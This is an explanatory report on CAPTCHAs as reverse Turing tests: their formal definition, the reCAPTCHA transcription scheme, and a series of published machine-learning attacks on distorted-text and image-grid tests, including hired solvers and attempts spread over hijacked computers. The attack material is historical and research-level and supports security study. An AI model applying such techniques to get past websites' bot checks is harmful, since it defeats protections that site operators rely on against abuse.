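# CAPTCHAs and reverse Turing tests as AI grows more capable

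## What a CAPTCHA is and why it is called a reverse Turing test

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer sets and marks to tell people from programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Most web users have seen one, perhaps as a line of warped letters to retype or a grid of photographs in which to click every bus. The test should let a person through in a few seconds and keep programs out. Websites use it to protect services that do little harm when one person uses them but can be abused by a program that uses them a million times, such as free email accounts, online polls and password prompts.

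A poll from November 1999 illustrates the problem. The technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science, and logged each voter's network address to prevent double voting. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and the next day students at MIT wrote their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), who were at Carnegie Mellon, tell this story at the start of *CAPTCHA*, the paper that formally defined the CAPTCHA.

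### Turing's game with a machine as the judge

The "Turing test" in the name comes from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a practical test. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman and has to say which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

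Machines took longer than that, but they are now well past the mark. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, where the language and culture were expected to cause the model difficulty. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. A five-minute text chat with a human judge would therefore be a poor way to keep programs out today.

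In a CAPTCHA, a program replaces the human judge. The program cannot follow up an odd answer on a hunch, so it needs a question whose correct answer it already has. It tests one candidate at a time, with no second player for comparison. It also tests one narrow ability, such as reading distorted letters, whereas Turing's interrogator could ask about sonnets and then about chess. Turing wanted to know how well a machine could do, but websites use CAPTCHAs to make machines fail, which an early news article, *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, described as "the opposite of Turing's goal".

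A CAPTCHA is called a "reverse Turing test" because a machine judges whether the one taking it is human. The phrase can also mean a test in which a person tries to pass as a machine, so passing one can mean seeming human or seeming to be a machine. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) contain a definition of the second kind, in which an AI system asks the questions and the human passes if the system classifies them as a machine. Turing considered a man pretending to be the machine and thought he would do badly, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once.

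Other writers use the phrase more broadly. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) uses "reverse" as a synonym for the "inverted" Turing test that Watt proposed in 1996, which tests whether an AI interrogator can tell people from machines as well as a human observer can. *Dual Turing Test* (2025) uses "reverse" for programs that distinguish machine-written text from human-written text. There are also now tests that only a machine should pass, such as the one in *aCAPTCHA* (2026). In the literature on CAPTCHAs, the phrase nearly always means a test in which a machine judge checks for a human, and this report uses it in that sense from here on.

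### From Naor's manuscript to AltaVista and Yahoo!

The idea first appears in *Verification of a human in the loop*, an unpublished manuscript by the computer scientist Moni Naor. Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, dates it to 1996, while von Ahn and colleagues date it to 1997. Naor suggested that a web service should give each user a small problem before handling a request. People should find the problem easy, and the best known programs should fail on "a non-negligible fraction of the instances", a modest demand because programs could still succeed some of the time. According to Yampolskiy, Naor also wanted problems that a computer could produce in bulk with their solutions, that people could answer with a menu choice or a few keystrokes, and that programs would still fail after the designers disclosed how they made the problems. Von Ahn and colleagues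 credit him with crucial intuitions, but not with a worked-out test or a formal definition.

AltaVista, then a leading search engine, had an "Add-URL" page where anyone could submit a web address for indexing. Some people wrote programs that submitted huge numbers of addresses to push their own pages up the rankings, so in 1997 Andrei Broder and his colleagues built a test to filter the programs out. Lillibridge, Abadi and colleagues (2001) describe the test in the patent *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*. The server picks random characters (they suggest eight), draws them in different fonts, stretches them, lets neighbours overlap, bends the line they sit on and places the result over a confusing background such as a maze. The user has about five minutes to type the characters.

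The server can check any number of tests without storing the answers. Along with the picture, it sends a hash, a value that is easy to compute from its inputs but very hard to reverse. The inputs are the right answer, the time, the user's request and a secret kept only on the server. The user's browser returns the hash with the typed guess. The server then computes a new hash with the guess in place of the right answer, and if the two hashes match, the guess was right.

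Broder told Baird and Popat that the filter had cut spam submissions by "over 95%" (*Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis*, 2002). This is the company's own figure, and the paper gives no method for it. Lillibridge and colleagues had expected the filter to reduce the abuse to a trickle but not end it, since a person can always submit pages by hand, one at a time.

In September 2000 Udi Manber, chief scientist of Yahoo!, told researchers at Carnegie Mellon that programs were entering chat rooms and steering people towards advertising sites. He asked the cryptographer Manuel Blum and his students for an "easy to use reverse Turing test" that would keep the programs out. Blum, Luis von Ahn and John Langford coined "CAPTCHA" and built a distorted-text test called Gimpy, and Yahoo! adopted a simplified version. With Nicholas Hopper they then wrote the 2003 paper, in which they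 tried to define such a test precisely.

### Why the test must be public, and make and mark its own questions

"Public" refers to the code. Von Ahn and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how the test works and lacks only the random numbers it draws for each challenge. As an example of what this rules out, they describe a test based on a large secret book in English. The test shows either a paragraph from the book or one written by a text-generating program, and asks whether the paragraph makes sense. In 2003 no program could write a whole paragraph that made sense, so the test might have worked fairly well. But an attacker who got hold of the book could pass by looking paragraphs up, without any program becoming better at reading. Any commercial test that relies on a hidden stock of images or on secret code falls outside this definition, even if its maker calls it a CAPTCHA.

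A fixed set of questions has a similar weakness, because attackers can collect the answers until they have most of them. The test therefore has to generate new questions along with their answers, even though, by assumption, no program can work out the answers from the questions. Distorted text solves this problem because the program starts with the answer. It picks a word and then distorts a picture of it, which is easy for a computer to do but was hard for one to reverse.

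Most hard problems don't give a program a way to set questions that other programs can't answer. Von Ahn and colleagues badly wanted a CAPTCHA based on understanding text, because tests of sight or hearing exclude people who lack that sense. But programs were about as bad at writing sensible text as at judging it, so a program could not set a text test that other programs would reliably fail.

A computer has to mark the test, because free email services were facing programs that signed up for thousands of accounts a minute, and no human examiner could keep pace. Marking is also easier when an answer is plainly right or wrong. Baird and Popat counted this in favour of text, because a word corresponds to one sequence of keystrokes, while a photograph of a natural scene may have several reasonable descriptions.

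### The 2003 definition

Nobody can prove that programs in general will fail a test that people pass. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that the human brain, which they count as a program, passes it. They therefore used an approach from cryptography. Cryptographers cannot prove that factoring large numbers is hard, so they assume it is and then prove that anyone who broke the code could also factor the numbers. The 2003 definition uses an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence in place of factoring.

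A test is *(α, β)-human executable* if at least a share α of people each pass it with probability greater than β. Only trials with real people can establish this. For example, if α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, at least 95% of people must each have a better than 90% chance of passing. The definition sets no minimum pass rate for everyone else.

An *AI problem* consists of a set of questions S, a probability distribution D over those questions, and a function f that gives the right answers. Some fraction of people must be able to answer the questions. A program is a *(δ, τ) solution* if it answers a question drawn from D correctly with probability at least δ, in time at most τ. The problem is *(δ, τ)-hard* if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and the AI community agrees that finding one is hard.

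Putting the two sides together, a test V is an *(α, β, η)-CAPTCHA* if it is (α, β)-human executable and there is a (δ, τ)-hard AI problem P, along with a conversion program A, such that

If any program B passes the test V with probability greater than η, then the program A, using B as a component, is a (δ, τ) solution to the problem P.

Computer scientists call this kind of conversion a reduction. Suppose the test shows distorted words, and researchers agree that no current program can read even 5% of them within ten seconds. Then δ is 0.05, τ is ten seconds, and η can also be 0.05. If someone writes a program that passes 30% of the time within that limit, the conversion is trivial because the program's answers are already readings of the distorted words. The program has therefore done something the researchers thought programs could not yet do.

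Other reductions lose a lot on the way. Von Ahn and colleagues also designed a test called MATCHA, which shows two pictures and asks whether one is a distorted copy of the other. The hard problem behind it is to take a distorted picture and find its original among n pictures. The conversion pairs the distorted picture with each of the n candidates, lets the program say which pairs match, and picks one of the matches at random. A program that passes MATCHA with probability η then finds the original with probability at least

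> η / (1 + 2n(1 − η)).

With n = 1,000, a program that passes 99% of the time finds the right picture at least 4.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among equally likely pictures. For a program that passes 90% of the time, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.45%. These minimums are low because even rare false matches add up over a thousand comparisons.

The weak point of this definition is the word "hard". Yampolskiy observes that it makes hardness a matter of democratic consensus, since a problem counts as hard if researchers say it is. Von Ahn and colleagues reply that cryptography also rests on what its community agrees to assume. They admit that the comparison has limits, because someone worried about the factoring of 1,024-bit numbers can move to 2,048 bits, while a distorted word has no comparable parameter to increase. They also report that many AI researchers expected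 every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. But a CAPTCHA only has to hold for the few minutes in which someone answers it. A program written next year cannot affect tests already taken, whereas an encrypted letter may have to stay secret for decades. When one problem is solved, a website can switch to another if one is available.

### The win-win argument

The paper's boldest claim is that something good happens even when a CAPTCHA breaks. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

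1. The test rests on a precisely stated problem that AI researchers cannot yet solve.
2. Anyone whose program passes the test more often than η can turn that program into a solution to the problem.
3. A solution would be useful for something besides passing the test.
4. So either no program passes more often than η, and the test tells people from programs, or some program does, and somebody has solved a useful AI problem.

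Step 3 is a choice the designer has to make, and von Ahn and colleagues took it seriously. They showed that solutions to their image problems would let two people use ordinary pictures to hide messages that would survive tampering. Another use they mentioned was helping copyright owners find altered copies of songs. Factoring, by contrast, is useful mainly for breaking codes. Von Ahn and colleagues also hoped that malicious programmers would end up doing AI research. But other researchers might not learn of the results, since a spammer who solves a hard vision problem has good reason to keep the solution secret.

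Under the formal definition, a program cannot pass a CAPTCHA by a shortcut that avoids solving the problem, because the problem is defined by a distribution of questions and any program that answers them has solved it. But that problem can be as narrow as the test. PessimalPrint, a distorted-text test that Baird and Popat describe, drew its words from a list of 70, so a program that sorted the distorted images into 70 categories would beat it and might be useless on a real page. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in the test at Yahoo!. A program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik already passed it about 80% of the time. Mori and Malik considered the program a real advance in text recognition, but there was no proof that such a program could read text distorted in other ways. How much AI gains from a broken test depends on how general the problem was, and general problems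 are the hardest to generate and mark automatically.

Some shortcuts don't require a better way to solve the puzzle. In a replay, an attacker reuses one solved riddle for many requests, so Lillibridge and colleagues had the server refuse repeats. A reduction applies only to the test and does not show whether the website around it is secure.

Hired solvers are a more serious problem for the argument. An attacker can pay people to solve the puzzles, for as little as $0.50 per 1,000 according to *NGCaptcha* (2025). The attacker then gets in without anyone solving an AI problem, an outcome that step 4 leaves out because it considers only programs. One can answer that the test still did its literal job, since a human solved it, and that it put a price on something that used to be free. At that rate, a million accounts cost $500 in solving fees, which would stop only attackers who make less than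 a twentieth of a cent per account. This is a fair defence of CAPTCHAs as a security measure, but not of the win-win argument.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A CAPTCHA makes a *false acceptance* when it treats a program as a person and a *false rejection* when it treats a person as a program. Baird and Popat report that the Carnegie Mellon group wanted the test to accept virtually all people, including young and naive users, and reject virtually all machines. With a single puzzle, these aims conflict, because adding distortion to stop more programs will usually stop more people too.

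Repeating a CAPTCHA can make it less likely both to reject people and to admit programs, but only if people do better than programs on a single puzzle. Von Ahn and colleagues give the example of a program that passes 10% of the time. Requiring two passes in a row cuts its chance to 1%, but a person who passes 90% of single puzzles then succeeds only 81% of the time. Requiring at least three passes out of five works better, because the person then succeeds 99.1% of the time and the program 0.9%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that people will complete five puzzles for an email account, which many won't.

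A test that makes a fair number of errors can still be useful. Suppose a site gets 10,000 sign-up attempts in a day, 9,000 of them from programs, and uses a test that programs pass 5% of the time and people pass 90% of the time. It will admit 450 programs and 900 people, which cuts programs' share of new accounts from nine in ten to one in three. A program's owner can try again, but each account will take 20 attempts on average, and the site can refuse service after too many wrong answers. Similarly, according to *Using Character Recognition and Segmentation to Tell Computer from Humans*, Microsoft's distorted-text test for its Hotmail email service significantly reduced daily registrations and caused little extra work for customer support.

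The 100 people the imaginary site turned away can also try again, but this helps only those who failed by bad luck. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that colour-blind people might do poorly on a test that requires telling colours apart, and a blind person will fail a distorted-text image no matter how many new ones the site offers. With α = 0.95, a valid CAPTCHA could permanently lock out 50,000 of a site's million users.

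## Distorted text, from Gimpy to the first reCAPTCHA

Blum's group at Carnegie Mellon built Gimpy after Yahoo! asked for help. The test drew ten words from a list of 411, laid them over one another in pairs, bent them and added clutter behind them. The user had to type any three. Some words came up twice, so a typical picture held about seven different ones. EZ-Gimpy, the simplified version on Yahoo!'s sign-up page, showed one bent word from a list of 561, often with a grid or a texture behind it.

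The character-reading software of about 2000 handled clean print well but failed on these pictures. Such software usually separates dark ink from light paper, cuts each line into letters at the gaps, and compares each letter with stored shapes. A textured background produces edges everywhere, so the software cannot separate ink from paper. Grid lines join separate letters, and bending moves the strokes away from the stored shapes. Gimpy made the task harder by running a second word straight through the first. Even a person can barely read a letter-sized patch of a Gimpy picture and has to take in the whole word.

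### Mori and Malik's attack

Two computer vision researchers at Berkeley, Mori and Malik (2003), described the first successful attack in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*. To describe a shape, their program picks a point on an edge and records the rough direction and distance of the other edge points. This record changes little when a letter bends or loses some of its edges, so the program can still match the letter to a clean copy.

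For EZ-Gimpy, the program compared a few dozen points in the picture with about 2,600 points from clean letters, and listed the letters that might be present and where. It then linked letters that could stand next to each other. It kept a word from the list of 561 only if every run of three letters in the word appeared among the links, which usually left between one and ten words. Finally, the program bent clean letters to fit the picture and answered with the word that fitted best. It was right on 158 of 191 pictures, or 83%. A second program, which matched whole words instead of building them from letters, got 176 right, or 92%.

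Only the whole-word program worked on Gimpy. It looked for the first or last two letters of a word, which tend to survive the overlap, and used them to narrow the list of possible words to about 20 and then to about four. After guessing one word of a pair, it erased the edges that the guess accounted for and searched what was left for the other word. It named three correct words in eight of 24 pictures, or 33%. The sample is small, so the true rate could be a good deal lower, but even at 10%, a program that can try thousands of times would get in.

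Two features of the tests helped the attackers. The code was public, as the 2003 definition required, so Mori and Malik could generate as many practice pictures as they wanted. The word lists were also short. Choosing among EZ-Gimpy's 561 words is much easier than reading without a list, and blind guessing would pass the test once in 561 tries on average.

### Finding the letters was the hard part

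In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Microsoft researchers Chellapilla and Simard (2004) attacked six tests then in use on the web without using the word lists. They split each attack into segmentation, which means working out where each letter is, and recognition, which means identifying it. For segmentation, they wrote simple image-processing rules by hand, such as thickening and then thinning the strokes so that fine lines vanish. EZ-Gimpy was easy to clean up because its letters were always black, whatever the background. For recognition, they used a convolutional neural network, a program that learns small visual filters from labelled examples and applies them across an image.

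A program passes only if it finds the letters and then reads every one of them correctly. For a test with n letters,

> pass rate = (share of pictures in which it finds the letters) × (share of letters it reads correctly)ⁿ.

| Test | Finds the letters | Reads a letter correctly | Average length | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
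| Yahoo!, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo!, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

The network read between 82% and 96% of single letters in every test, but the share of pictures in which the rules found the letters ran from 10% to 95%. That second figure is what separates the strong tests from the weak ones. Google's test had no clutter at all. It held up better than most because its letters touched one another along a curved line, and the rules could not tell where to cut. (Chellapilla and Simard also write that most errors came from segmentation. By their own figures this is not true of Mailblocks or Register.com, where misread letters spoiled more answers than missed ones did.)

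They wanted programs to pass less than once in 10,000 tries, so even 4.9% was far too high. They derived that target by comparing the cost of an automatic attempt with the cost of paying a person. To meet it, they made segmentation harder. A test they designed for Microsoft's Hotmail scattered extra arcs among the letters, so that a program would find many things that looked like parts of letters. If it finds 20 candidates and only eight are real, a random choice of eight is right once in 125,970 tries. An attacker would also have to write new rules whenever Microsoft changed the fonts or the arcs.

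### The first reCAPTCHA

The next important design, reCAPTCHA, took its difficult words from old books. Carnegie Mellon University announced it as a free service in 2007. Von Ahn had conceived it because people were spending more than 150,000 hours a day on CAPTCHAs with no benefit to anyone. Libraries were then scanning old books and newspapers, and on faded pages the software that turned the scans into text failed on about a fifth of the words. Those words suited a CAPTCHA because they were hard for software and easy for people.

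There was an obvious snag. The server could not mark an answer that nobody had, and von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, explain how they got round it by showing two words at once:

1. Two character-reading programs process a scanned page. If they disagree about a word, or the word is not in an English dictionary, the system marks it as suspicious.
2. The server pairs this unknown word with a control word whose answer it already has. It distorts both further and shows them in random order.
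3. The user types both words without being told which is which. If the control word is right, the server lets the user through and records the other answer as a vote.
4. Other users see the same unknown word, each time with a new distortion. A person's answer counts as one vote and a program's reading as half a vote. The system accepts a spelling once it has at least 2.5 votes, so two people are enough if one of the programs agrees with them, and otherwise it takes three.
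5. If the first three people agree with each other and both programs had it wrong, the word becomes a control word for later users. If six people give up on a word before the system has accepted a spelling, the system discards it.

About 68% of the words needed only two people to decipher them. To check the results, two professionals transcribed 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, printed between 1860 and 1970. Of the 24,080 words, reCAPTCHA got 99.1% right, compared with 83.5% for a standard character-reading program. The professionals' transcript originally had 189 errors, only slightly fewer than reCAPTCHA's 216. In reCAPTCHA's first year, users solved more than 1.2 billion challenges and deciphered over 440 million words, equivalent to about 17,600 books.

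It was also a good CAPTCHA for its time. People passed 96.1% of the challenges overall, and as few as 92.6% in some countries where English is not the native language. The published attacks failed every time von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues tried them on it. They attributed this to the mixture of distortions, because fading and scanner noise vary in ways that are hard to model, while the artificial bends in an ordinary test come from a narrow range that a program can learn.

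However, the security claim assumes that no attacker has obtained the private database of control words, so reCAPTCHA did not quite meet the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, which von Ahn had helped write.

Each accepted word also produced a picture of text paired with its correct transcription, which is what programs need to learn to read. Researchers had been creating such pairs by hand, and Chellapilla and Simard's project had 2,500 pictures labelled this way for each experiment. By 2008, reCAPTCHA was collecting more than four million transcriptions a day. While proving that they could read better than machines, its users were also producing material that machines could learn from. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues acknowledged part of this connection, reasoning that any program able to pass their test legitimately would directly improve the software used to digitise books.

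### Fifteen popular websites in 2011

By 2011 most designers had taken the advice about segmentation. In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) tested how well the designers had applied it. The three Stanford researchers built a general tool, Decaptcha, and ran it on CAPTCHAs from 15 popular websites and CAPTCHA providers, using 1,000 unseen pictures for each. They counted a test as broken if at least 1% of the tool's answers were right, because they thought a threshold of one in 10,000 was too strict to be achievable.

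Decaptcha broke 13 of the 15. Of the pictures it answered, it got 93% right on Megaupload, 70% on the games company Blizzard, 43% on eBay, 25% on Wikipedia and 5% on the Chinese search engine Baidu. It could skip pictures. On CNN's test, for example, it answered half of them and got 16% of those right. An attacker can also skip pictures, so accuracy on the answered ones is a reasonable measure, but it is not the pass rate over all challenges.

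Decaptcha broke many of the tests by exploiting details that had little to do with reading. eBay ran its characters together to hide the gaps from programs, but it always used six digits of nearly equal width, so Decaptcha cut the picture into pieces of about the right size. Blizzard put scenes from its games behind the letters, and the tool deleted everything not close to the colour of the text. Slashdot used real words, so a spellchecker raised the tool's success rate from 24% to 35%. Bursztein and colleagues also dismissed Microsoft's older approach of adding lines that do not cross several letters, because other researchers had shown it to be totally insecure.

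Only Google's own test and reCAPTCHA, which Google had bought in 2009, resisted completely. Both ran their letters together, and Google's test also varied the number and size of the letters, so a program could not use them to guess where one letter ended and the next began. The only way left to break the two tests was to read the letters without separating them first.

### Networks that separate and read together

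Google's own engineers did this while working on maps. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to read house numbers in street photographs, where the digits may be crooked, shaded or partly hidden. They dropped the hand-written rules for finding digits and trained a single deep network on whole pictures. One output of the network gives a probability for each possible length of the number, and a further output for each position gives a probability for each possible digit there. For a picture X, the probability of a particular sequence s₁ … sₙ is

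> P(length = n | X) × P(first = s₁ | X) × … × P(nth = sₙ | X).

The network outputs the sequence with the highest probability. The formula for that probability resembles Chellapilla and Simard's, with one factor for the layout and one for each character, but the network is not given the characters' positions. Training adjusts all of its layers together, and Goodfellow and colleagues suspect that the early layers learn to locate and separate the characters while the later ones recognize them. In their experiments, shallower networks did worse, even with more parameters.

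They then tried a similar network on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text, in which words had up to eight characters. After training on millions of pictures, it correctly transcribed 99.8% of a test set of 100,000, including capitals. By then the puzzles used synthetic text, which a program drew from a known answer, so whoever ran the program could produce unlimited labelled pictures for training. Some of the engineers worked on reCAPTCHA itself, and they argued that the service was still effective because it had come to rely on other signals about the visitor. But they accepted that distorted text alone was now a much weaker test.

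Outside attackers could take the same approach without Google's data or computers. *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, 2014) described a general attack that separated and read the letters at the same time, without hand-made rules for each website. Its targets included newer versions of Baidu's test and reCAPTCHA.

In 2017 the AI company Vicarious published *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* in *Science*. The paper introduced the recursive cortical network, which learned to read reCAPTCHA from about five clean examples of each character. If attackers had still needed millions of training pictures, text might have lasted a little longer on websites that could change their distortions faster than attackers could collect labelled examples. Vicarious built in some assumptions, including that an object's outline is separate from its surface and that objects are separate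 from their background. These assumptions let the network recognise a letter partly covered by another without training on thousands of overlapping examples.

Vicarious's system passed 67% of reCAPTCHA's text challenges and around 57% of those from Yahoo! and PayPal, according to The World's *CAPTCHAs are supposed to separate humans from robots online* (2017). Vicarious had announced the result in 2013 without publishing a paper, and Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes* (2017) notes that critics wanted a peer-reviewed paper before they would believe it.

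The built-in assumptions turned out to be unnecessary. *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports an ordinary convolutional network that trained on just 500 labelled reCAPTCHA pictures. It was 10% more accurate than Vicarious's network on 5,000 new ones, and a deeper version that also trained on altered copies of the pictures was 20% more accurate, which put it above Vicarious's estimate of human performance. The network also had to get capital letters right, which Vicarious had not required. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because 500 real challenges are better preparation than the few clean letters Vicarious used. That difference hardly matters to an attacker, who could buy 500 labels for 25 cents at the cheapest hired solvers' rates.

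### Why more distortion did not help

Throughout these years, CAPTCHA designers usually responded to an attack by making the text harder to read. This works only if the change hinders programs more than it hinders people, and early evidence suggested that it often hindered people more.

Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, tested people and a neural network on text distorted in the same ways at increasing strengths. The people were employees of a large software company, most of them graduates. One distortion rippled the strokes of each letter. People read the rippled text well up to a strength of about 45 and very badly from 70 onwards, but the network misread only 3.5% of letters at 80. Another distortion stretched and bent whole letters. People's accuracy dropped sharply above a strength of 270, but the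 network still read about 92% of letters correctly at 360.

The network had an advantage because it saw one letter at a time, already centred, and had trained on 90,000 examples at each setting, while the people read strings of eight letters without any training. The experiment still shows that bending the letters was the wrong way to keep programs out, though not that a program of 2005 would have beaten people at the whole test. Clutter was a better choice at the time. People still read over 90% of characters through nearly every number of thin crossing lines, and such lines could make it much harder for a program to find the letters. Chellapilla and colleagues expected even this margin to shrink as programs improved, and it had mostly disappeared once networks learned to find the letters themselves.

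Larger alphabets were no better. When Bursztein and colleagues switched from digits alone to a mixture of digits, capitals and lowercase letters, their program's accuracy fell from 100% to 92%, and it needed 40 training examples instead of 10. People's accuracy fell further, from 98% to 82%. The researchers advised designers to avoid both complicated alphabets and distortion.

Failed attempts also hurt the website more than they slow the program. Suppose extra distortion cuts a program's pass rate from 40% to 20% and people's from 90% to 70%. The program then needs five attempts per account on average instead of two and a half, which adds a few seconds. But the website turns away three people in ten on their first try, and some of them will not come back.

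reCAPTCHA may have gone some way down this road. Its makers reported in 2008 that people passed 96.1% of the time, but the estimates that Bursztein and colleagues cite for hired solvers a few years later were only 72% to 75%. The two figures come from different methods, and some of the gap may be due to that. In any case Google gave up on text. *I'm not a human* (2016) describes text challenges gradually disappearing from the newer reCAPTCHA over six months, because they were harder for people than pictures were and programs could solve them anyway. Google shut down the original two-word service in March 2018.

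Reading distorted text no longer takes a purpose-built program. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on a set of CAPTCHAs. Five leading models transcribed between 98% and 100% of the text challenges.

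## Image grids, from Asirra to reCAPTCHA v2

By 2007, a distorted-text test that kept programs out was likely to keep many people out too. In *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets*, a patent application filed in 2007, Microsoft researchers Elson, Howell and Douceur (2009) called the gap between people's and programs' performance on text "disturbingly narrow". They wanted a task with a much wider gap and expected photographs to provide it, because recognising an animal in any pose, light or background was far harder for a program than reading a letter.

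Setting questions with photographs was harder because in 2007 no program could produce a convincing new photograph of a cat from the word "cat". The designer needed a large stock of photographs that people had already labelled, and had to keep the labels secret, so such a test did not meet the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA.

### Cats and dogs

In Microsoft's test, Asirra, the user saw twelve photographs of cats and dogs and had to select all the cats. The photographs came from Petfinder, a website that finds homes for homeless animals. Volunteers at thousands of shelters had labelled more than three million of them, and they added nearly 10,000 a day. In return for the photographs, Asirra put an "adopt me" link under each one.

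Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) reported in *Asirra* that people passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. They estimated that computers would have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, barring a major advance in machine vision. Random guessing passes a single challenge once in 4,096 tries, so their estimate presumably included the retry limits they also proposed.

Within months, *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) described a program that told cats from dogs with 82.7% accuracy. It used the colours and textures in the photographs to train support-vector machines, which learn a boundary between two groups of labelled examples. Asirra's labels were secret, so Golle first had to label a large number of pictures by hand.

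To pass, a program has to get all twelve photographs right. If it is right on 82.7% of single photographs and its mistakes are independent, its chance of passing is 0.827 to the twelfth power, or about 0.10. Golle put the pass rate at 10.3%. The designers had estimated 0.2% for an attack by machine vision, which corresponds to a program that is right on about 60% of single photographs.

Programs soon did much better than Golle's. In a cats-and-dogs contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, the winner was right 98.9% of the time, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014). The same arithmetic gives the pass rate such a program would have on Asirra, if it did equally well on Asirra's pictures:

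| | Right on one photograph | Right on all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.02% |
| Designers' estimate for machine vision | about 60% | 0.2% |
| Golle's program | 82.7% | 10% |
| Kaggle winner | 98.9% | 88% |
| People | about 99.97% | 99.6% |

(The figure for people on one photograph is calculated from their pass rate.) Using twelve photographs magnifies the difference between people and a mediocre program, but also any improvement in the program. Going from 60% to 82.7% on single photographs multiplied the pass rate by almost fifty.

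### Why one pass in ten is enough

If a program passes a single challenge with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in k attempts is

> 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.103, the chance of at least one success is 53% after seven attempts and 89% after twenty. A program can keep trying despite failing nine times out of ten, whereas a person would give up. An attacker who wants 10,000 accounts needs about 97,000 attempts, each of which costs almost nothing.

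The obvious defence is to limit attempts. Elson and his co-inventors proposed a "token bucket", which keeps a balance of tokens for each network address. In their example the balance starts at 100. Every answer uses one token, and every right answer adds five. When the balance is zero, the server rejects even a right answer but still adds the five tokens. A visitor who has run out therefore has to be right twice within about five attempts, which is easy for someone who passes 99% of the time.

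The effect on a program depends heavily on how accurate it already is. A program that answers a fraction p of challenges correctly earns an average of 5p tokens per attempt, so once its starting balance runs out, it has a token to spend on only about 5p of its attempts. Its correct answers count only on those attempts, so its long-run pass rate is about 5p². For blind guessing, the pass rate falls from one in 4,096 to one in 3.4 million, the figure Elson and colleagues give. For Golle's program, it falls only from 10.3% to 5.3%. Golle's program could also make about 200 attempts from each new address, and pass about 20 of them, before the starting balance ran out.

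Stricter settings would do better than this, and Golle thought Asirra still offered an appealing balance between security and convenience with suitable ones. He advised against another of the designers' ideas, "partial credit", which let users make a mistake or two over consecutive challenges and still pass. It was meant to help careless people, but Golle's program would get exactly eleven of the twelve photographs right about 26% of the time, so it would benefit far more than they would.

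Attackers can also get around any limit tied to a network address by spreading their attempts over thousands of hijacked computers, each with its own address and its own limit, as Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis (2016) point out in *I Am Robot*, their study of Google's test.

### The checkbox and the first grid

Google's reCAPTCHA v2 replaced the line of text with a box labelled "I'm not a robot". Shet (2014) announced it that December in *Are you a robot?*, citing Google's own success in breaking distorted text. Clicking the box sends Google the browser's cookies and technical details about the browser, which Google's software uses to estimate whether the visitor is a person. Visitors rated very likely to be a person pass immediately, and the rest get a puzzle. In one early week, more than 60% of the reCAPTCHA traffic at WordPress, and more than 80% at the games shop Humble Bundle, needed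 only the click.

The puzzle was a grid of nine small photographs, with a sample picture and usually a word such as "wine" above it. The user had to select the photographs that matched. This was easier on a phone than typing, and Google hoped it would also be harder for programs.

The image grid resisted automated solving for little more than a year. Sivakorn and colleagues built a program that compared the word in the puzzle with descriptive tags from existing online services that could tag any photograph. It solved 70.78% of 2,235 live challenges, taking about 19 seconds each. With no online service, only free software and pictures the researchers had labelled themselves, it still solved 41.57%.

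Google had made its test easier for the program than necessary. Ten kinds of content, most of them food, accounted for over 91% of the challenges. Photographs also repeated, and one sample picture appeared in 92 of the 700 challenges the researchers collected. Google also often accepted answers with one wrong selection. Facebook's similar test was even easier for the program, which solved 83.5% of 200 challenges. Facebook showed twelve photographs instead of nine, but they were sharper, and the wrong ones were unrelated to the right ones, whereas Google might fill a whole grid with food.

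The checkbox was also flawed, because a browser with a nine-day-old Google cookie usually passed with just a click, even if nobody had ever used it to browse the web. After Sivakorn and colleagues reported their findings, Google changed its risk analysis, removed the sample picture and ended the lenient marking.

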